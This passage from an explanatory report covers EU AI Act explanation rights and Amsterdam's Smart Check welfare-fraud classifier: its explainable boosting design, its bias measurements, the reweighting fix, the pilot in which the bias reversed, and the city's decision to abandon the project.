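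The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses one of these systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not prescribe LIME, SHAP or any other tool, and a list of input scores may not be clear enough for the person who receives it. The Act also does not specify which fairness measure to use or how much accuracy to give up for it.

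Most of these duties have yet to take effect. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk categories, so it will probably have little practical effect until those rules apply. In the meantime, Europeans who suspect that a classifier has treated them unfairly must rely mainly on older discrimination and data protection law.

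## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-check model

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a classifier that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city chose a model that people can read, tested it for bias, retrained it after the tests found bias, and dropped it after a live pilot. The city also gave journalists its code and error counts, so outsiders can follow the case in unusual detail.

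Amsterdam officials had recent scandals in mind when they tried to build a fair welfare-check model. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, reports that the national government used an algorithm to profile parents who claimed childcare benefits. The government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud and resigned over the affair in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a scorecard that counted gender, parenthood and neighbourhood as risk factors.

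Under the existing process, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's first reading, flag fewer applications and find errors in a larger share of those it flagged. The stated aim, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), was to keep people out of debt, since recipients must repay benefits they should not have received. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

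### A model that adds up 15 curves

Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, designed to be about as accurate as a random forest but much easier to read. With 15 inputs, it calculates

total = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

where β₀ is a starting value and xⱼ is the applicant's value for input j. Each fⱼ is a curve that assigns points to every possible value of that input, so anyone can plot it or use it as a lookup table. For a yes-or-no label, the usual way to turn the total into a score between 0 and 1 is

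score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

This type of model can also include terms for pairs of inputs.

*Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) explains how a program fits the curves. The program grows a small decision tree that uses only the first input, then a tree that uses only the second input to predict the remaining error. It continues through the last input and repeats the cycle many times. Adding up all the trees for one input gives that input's curve. Each tree changes the prediction so slightly that the order of the inputs makes little difference.

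On the Adult census data, Nori and colleagues measured how well several models ranked high earners above low earners, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.928, level with the best of four other models and ahead of logistic regression at 0.907.

Smart Check's inputs included whether applicants had applied for or received benefits before, the value of their assets and the number of addresses they had on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged applicants who scored above 0.56.

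In an invented example, an applicant starts at −0.20, gets +0.35 for earlier benefits, −0.15 for assets and +0.40 for the number of addresses, and gets nothing for the other inputs. The total is 0.40 and the score is 0.60, so the model flags the application. If the addresses added no points, the score would be 0.50 and the application would pass. The real model produces the same kind of list for each applicant. The list is exact because it contains the points the model adds up, whereas LIME fits an approximation and SHAP relies on an assumption about missing inputs.

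### Who the first model treated worse

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the following figures for the first version.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% |
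| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. As in the COMPAS dispute, the measures conflict because the two groups have different base rates. The figures in the table imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants were labelled "investigation-worthy".

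The city decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of all the people in each group. Officials reasoned that unnecessary investigations harm people and that groups should bear that burden equally. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups. The city's measure is also more practical because it requires checking only the people the model flags, while a false positive rate also requires knowing which of the others were honest.

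But the city's measure made the first model look less biased than it was. By that measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the difference was 70%. The two figures differ because the non-Dutch group contained fewer people labelled as having done nothing wrong, so the same number of wrong flags affected a larger share of them. Among ordinary applicants, most of whom are honest whatever their nationality, the two measures would be much closer.

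Lighthouse Reports also found that the first model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The way the city collected its data could explain why a model trained on the city's investigations reversed the caseworkers' bias. The records covered only people the city had investigated. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds, the investigators would clear more of them, and the records would make Dutch applicants look safer than they were. The 47% and 60% base rates fit this explanation, but they would also fit a real difference between the groups or prejudice among the investigators.

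### Reweighting the data

The city then changed how much each training record counted. Among people labeled "investigation-worthy", it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among people without that label, it did the reverse.

For example, suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants have a positive label. Giving each of the 60 a weight of 0.83 and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants a weight of 1.25 makes that group count as 50 positives and 50 negatives. Giving the 40 Western positives a weight of 1.25 and the 60 Western negatives a weight of 0.83 does the same for the Western group. Using an input as a proxy for nationality then does little to improve the model's fit to the weighted data. The city needed people's nationalities to set the weights, but the model did not use nationality as an input.

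The method worked on the test data, where the model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Other gaps remained or grew. The city had not tried to correct the bias against men, and the difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and reweighting increased that difference too. The city told the journalists that it had not checked for bias against parents.

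Even under Chouldechova's formula, a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

The city had some warning that a fairness correction might not last. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a study that a researcher named Goedhart completed at the City of Amsterdam in October 2020. Goedhart compared several fairness methods and found that they do not always work as promised and that much depends on the quality of the original data.

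### The pilot and the reversal

The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, but began in April according to the city's pages. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. When it flagged one, an employee checked whether the flag was justified, a second employee investigated if so, and a third made the final decision.

The bias came back in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation.

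The city's account is more favourable. According to its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The page gives no figures to support this. Lighthouse Reports, which published its data, points out that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The journalists' account therefore seems better supported, at least on performance.

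The bias results may fairly be called "inconclusive", however. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women. A test for the difference between the two rates would then give a z of only 1.4, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, z would be 2.1, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance.

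### Possible causes

The increase in flags has a likely explanation. More than 50% of the training records had a positive label, but in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A score of 0.56 therefore meant something different in the pilot. Suppose that half the training records and 7% of real applicants were investigation-worthy, and that the two sets of people were otherwise alike. The odds at the threshold would fall from 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, to

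1.27 × (0.07/0.93) ≈ 0.096

which is a probability of about 9%. The model would then have flagged many people who had roughly a one-in-ten chance of needing an investigation. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

Raising the threshold might not have removed the bias, and nobody has established why the bias reversed. The pilot used the reweighted model that had passed the earlier test, so the reversal was probably caused by who applied, how staff judged the flagged cases, or chance.

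The city may have overcorrected. It set the weights using people who had already been investigated, among whom non-Dutch people were labelled positive more often. If that difference was smaller among ordinary applicants, the correction would have been too large and shifted wrong flags towards Dutch people. But this does not explain the result for women, because the city had not reweighted by sex.

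The labels may also have contributed. The city admitted that staff could interpret "investigation-worthy" differently, so whether a flag counted as justified or as a mistake might have depended on which employee checked the application.

The data are too limited to decide between these explanations. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent it their code and received totals for eight ways of grouping applicants, such as by gender, citizenship and parenthood. Lighthouse Reports writes in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it knows of no earlier arrangement like this. The journalists had to trust the city to report the results honestly, and Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered them. More seriously, the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test records. Its new results for the reweighted model also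 differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were similar.

### What the readable model revealed

The curves showed staff exactly why the model flagged each applicant. The journalists could also work out how the model would score an imaginary applicant. This is more than an auditor can get from LIME or SHAP, but it did not reveal the bias against non-Dutch applicants. Nationality was not an input, so it had no curve. The city found the bias by counting errors for each group, which would have worked equally well on a model that nobody could interpret.

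The points on the curves add up, as SHAP scores do, so an auditor with the applicants' nationalities could have calculated exactly how much the number of addresses, for example, contributed to the higher totals of non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports' analysis uses error counts and does not include this calculation. The calculation would not show whether people with many addresses actually made more errors or whether investigators had looked harder at them.

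The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, objected to the use of year of birth in an early version of the model. The city removed this and other potentially discriminatory inputs before the pilot. The council needed only a list of the inputs to make this objection, and the city could have supplied one for any type of model.

### Staff, critics and benefit recipients

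The council still wanted the project stopped. In March 2022 it told the city that Smart Check affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said everyone on the council had opposed the project. Henk Kroon, who helps benefit recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that mistakes would become harder to correct.

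Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought no technical correction could make the system acceptable. He warned that reweighting by nationality might still leave the model biased against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, and that this bias would be hard to detect. The totals the journalists received cannot be used to test this, because they cover one characteristic at a time. De Zwart also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied.

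Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing but conceded that the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot, and the city council later agreed. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

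Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, found the decision difficult because it returned applicants to a human process that the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Van der Vliet agreed that this process discriminated and added that the council had always said so. Berkers has a strong point about fairness, but the pilot gave the city little reason to think the model was better.

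A later survey suggests that benefit recipients elsewhere share the Amsterdam recipients' distrust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports on more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain who chose between a slower decision by a human and a faster one by AI with a higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients chose the AI less often than other people did. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Offering an appeal to a human administrator increased trust only slightly.

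### Since the pilot

Bodaar told the journalists in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The register entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use.

In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the council, officials conceded that they could not prevent bias entirely because every person has some. They proposed a pilot that would add random checks to the usual ones to learn whether bias affected whom staff investigated. The random checks would provide results for people whom no caseworker had found suspicious, which Smart Check's training data lacked. They would also let the city estimate how often ordinary applications contain errors.

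Amsterdam promised a separate report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. That November, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) reviewed algorithm use in the ten largest Dutch cities, including Amsterdam, and found that the information the cities gave the public was inadequate.
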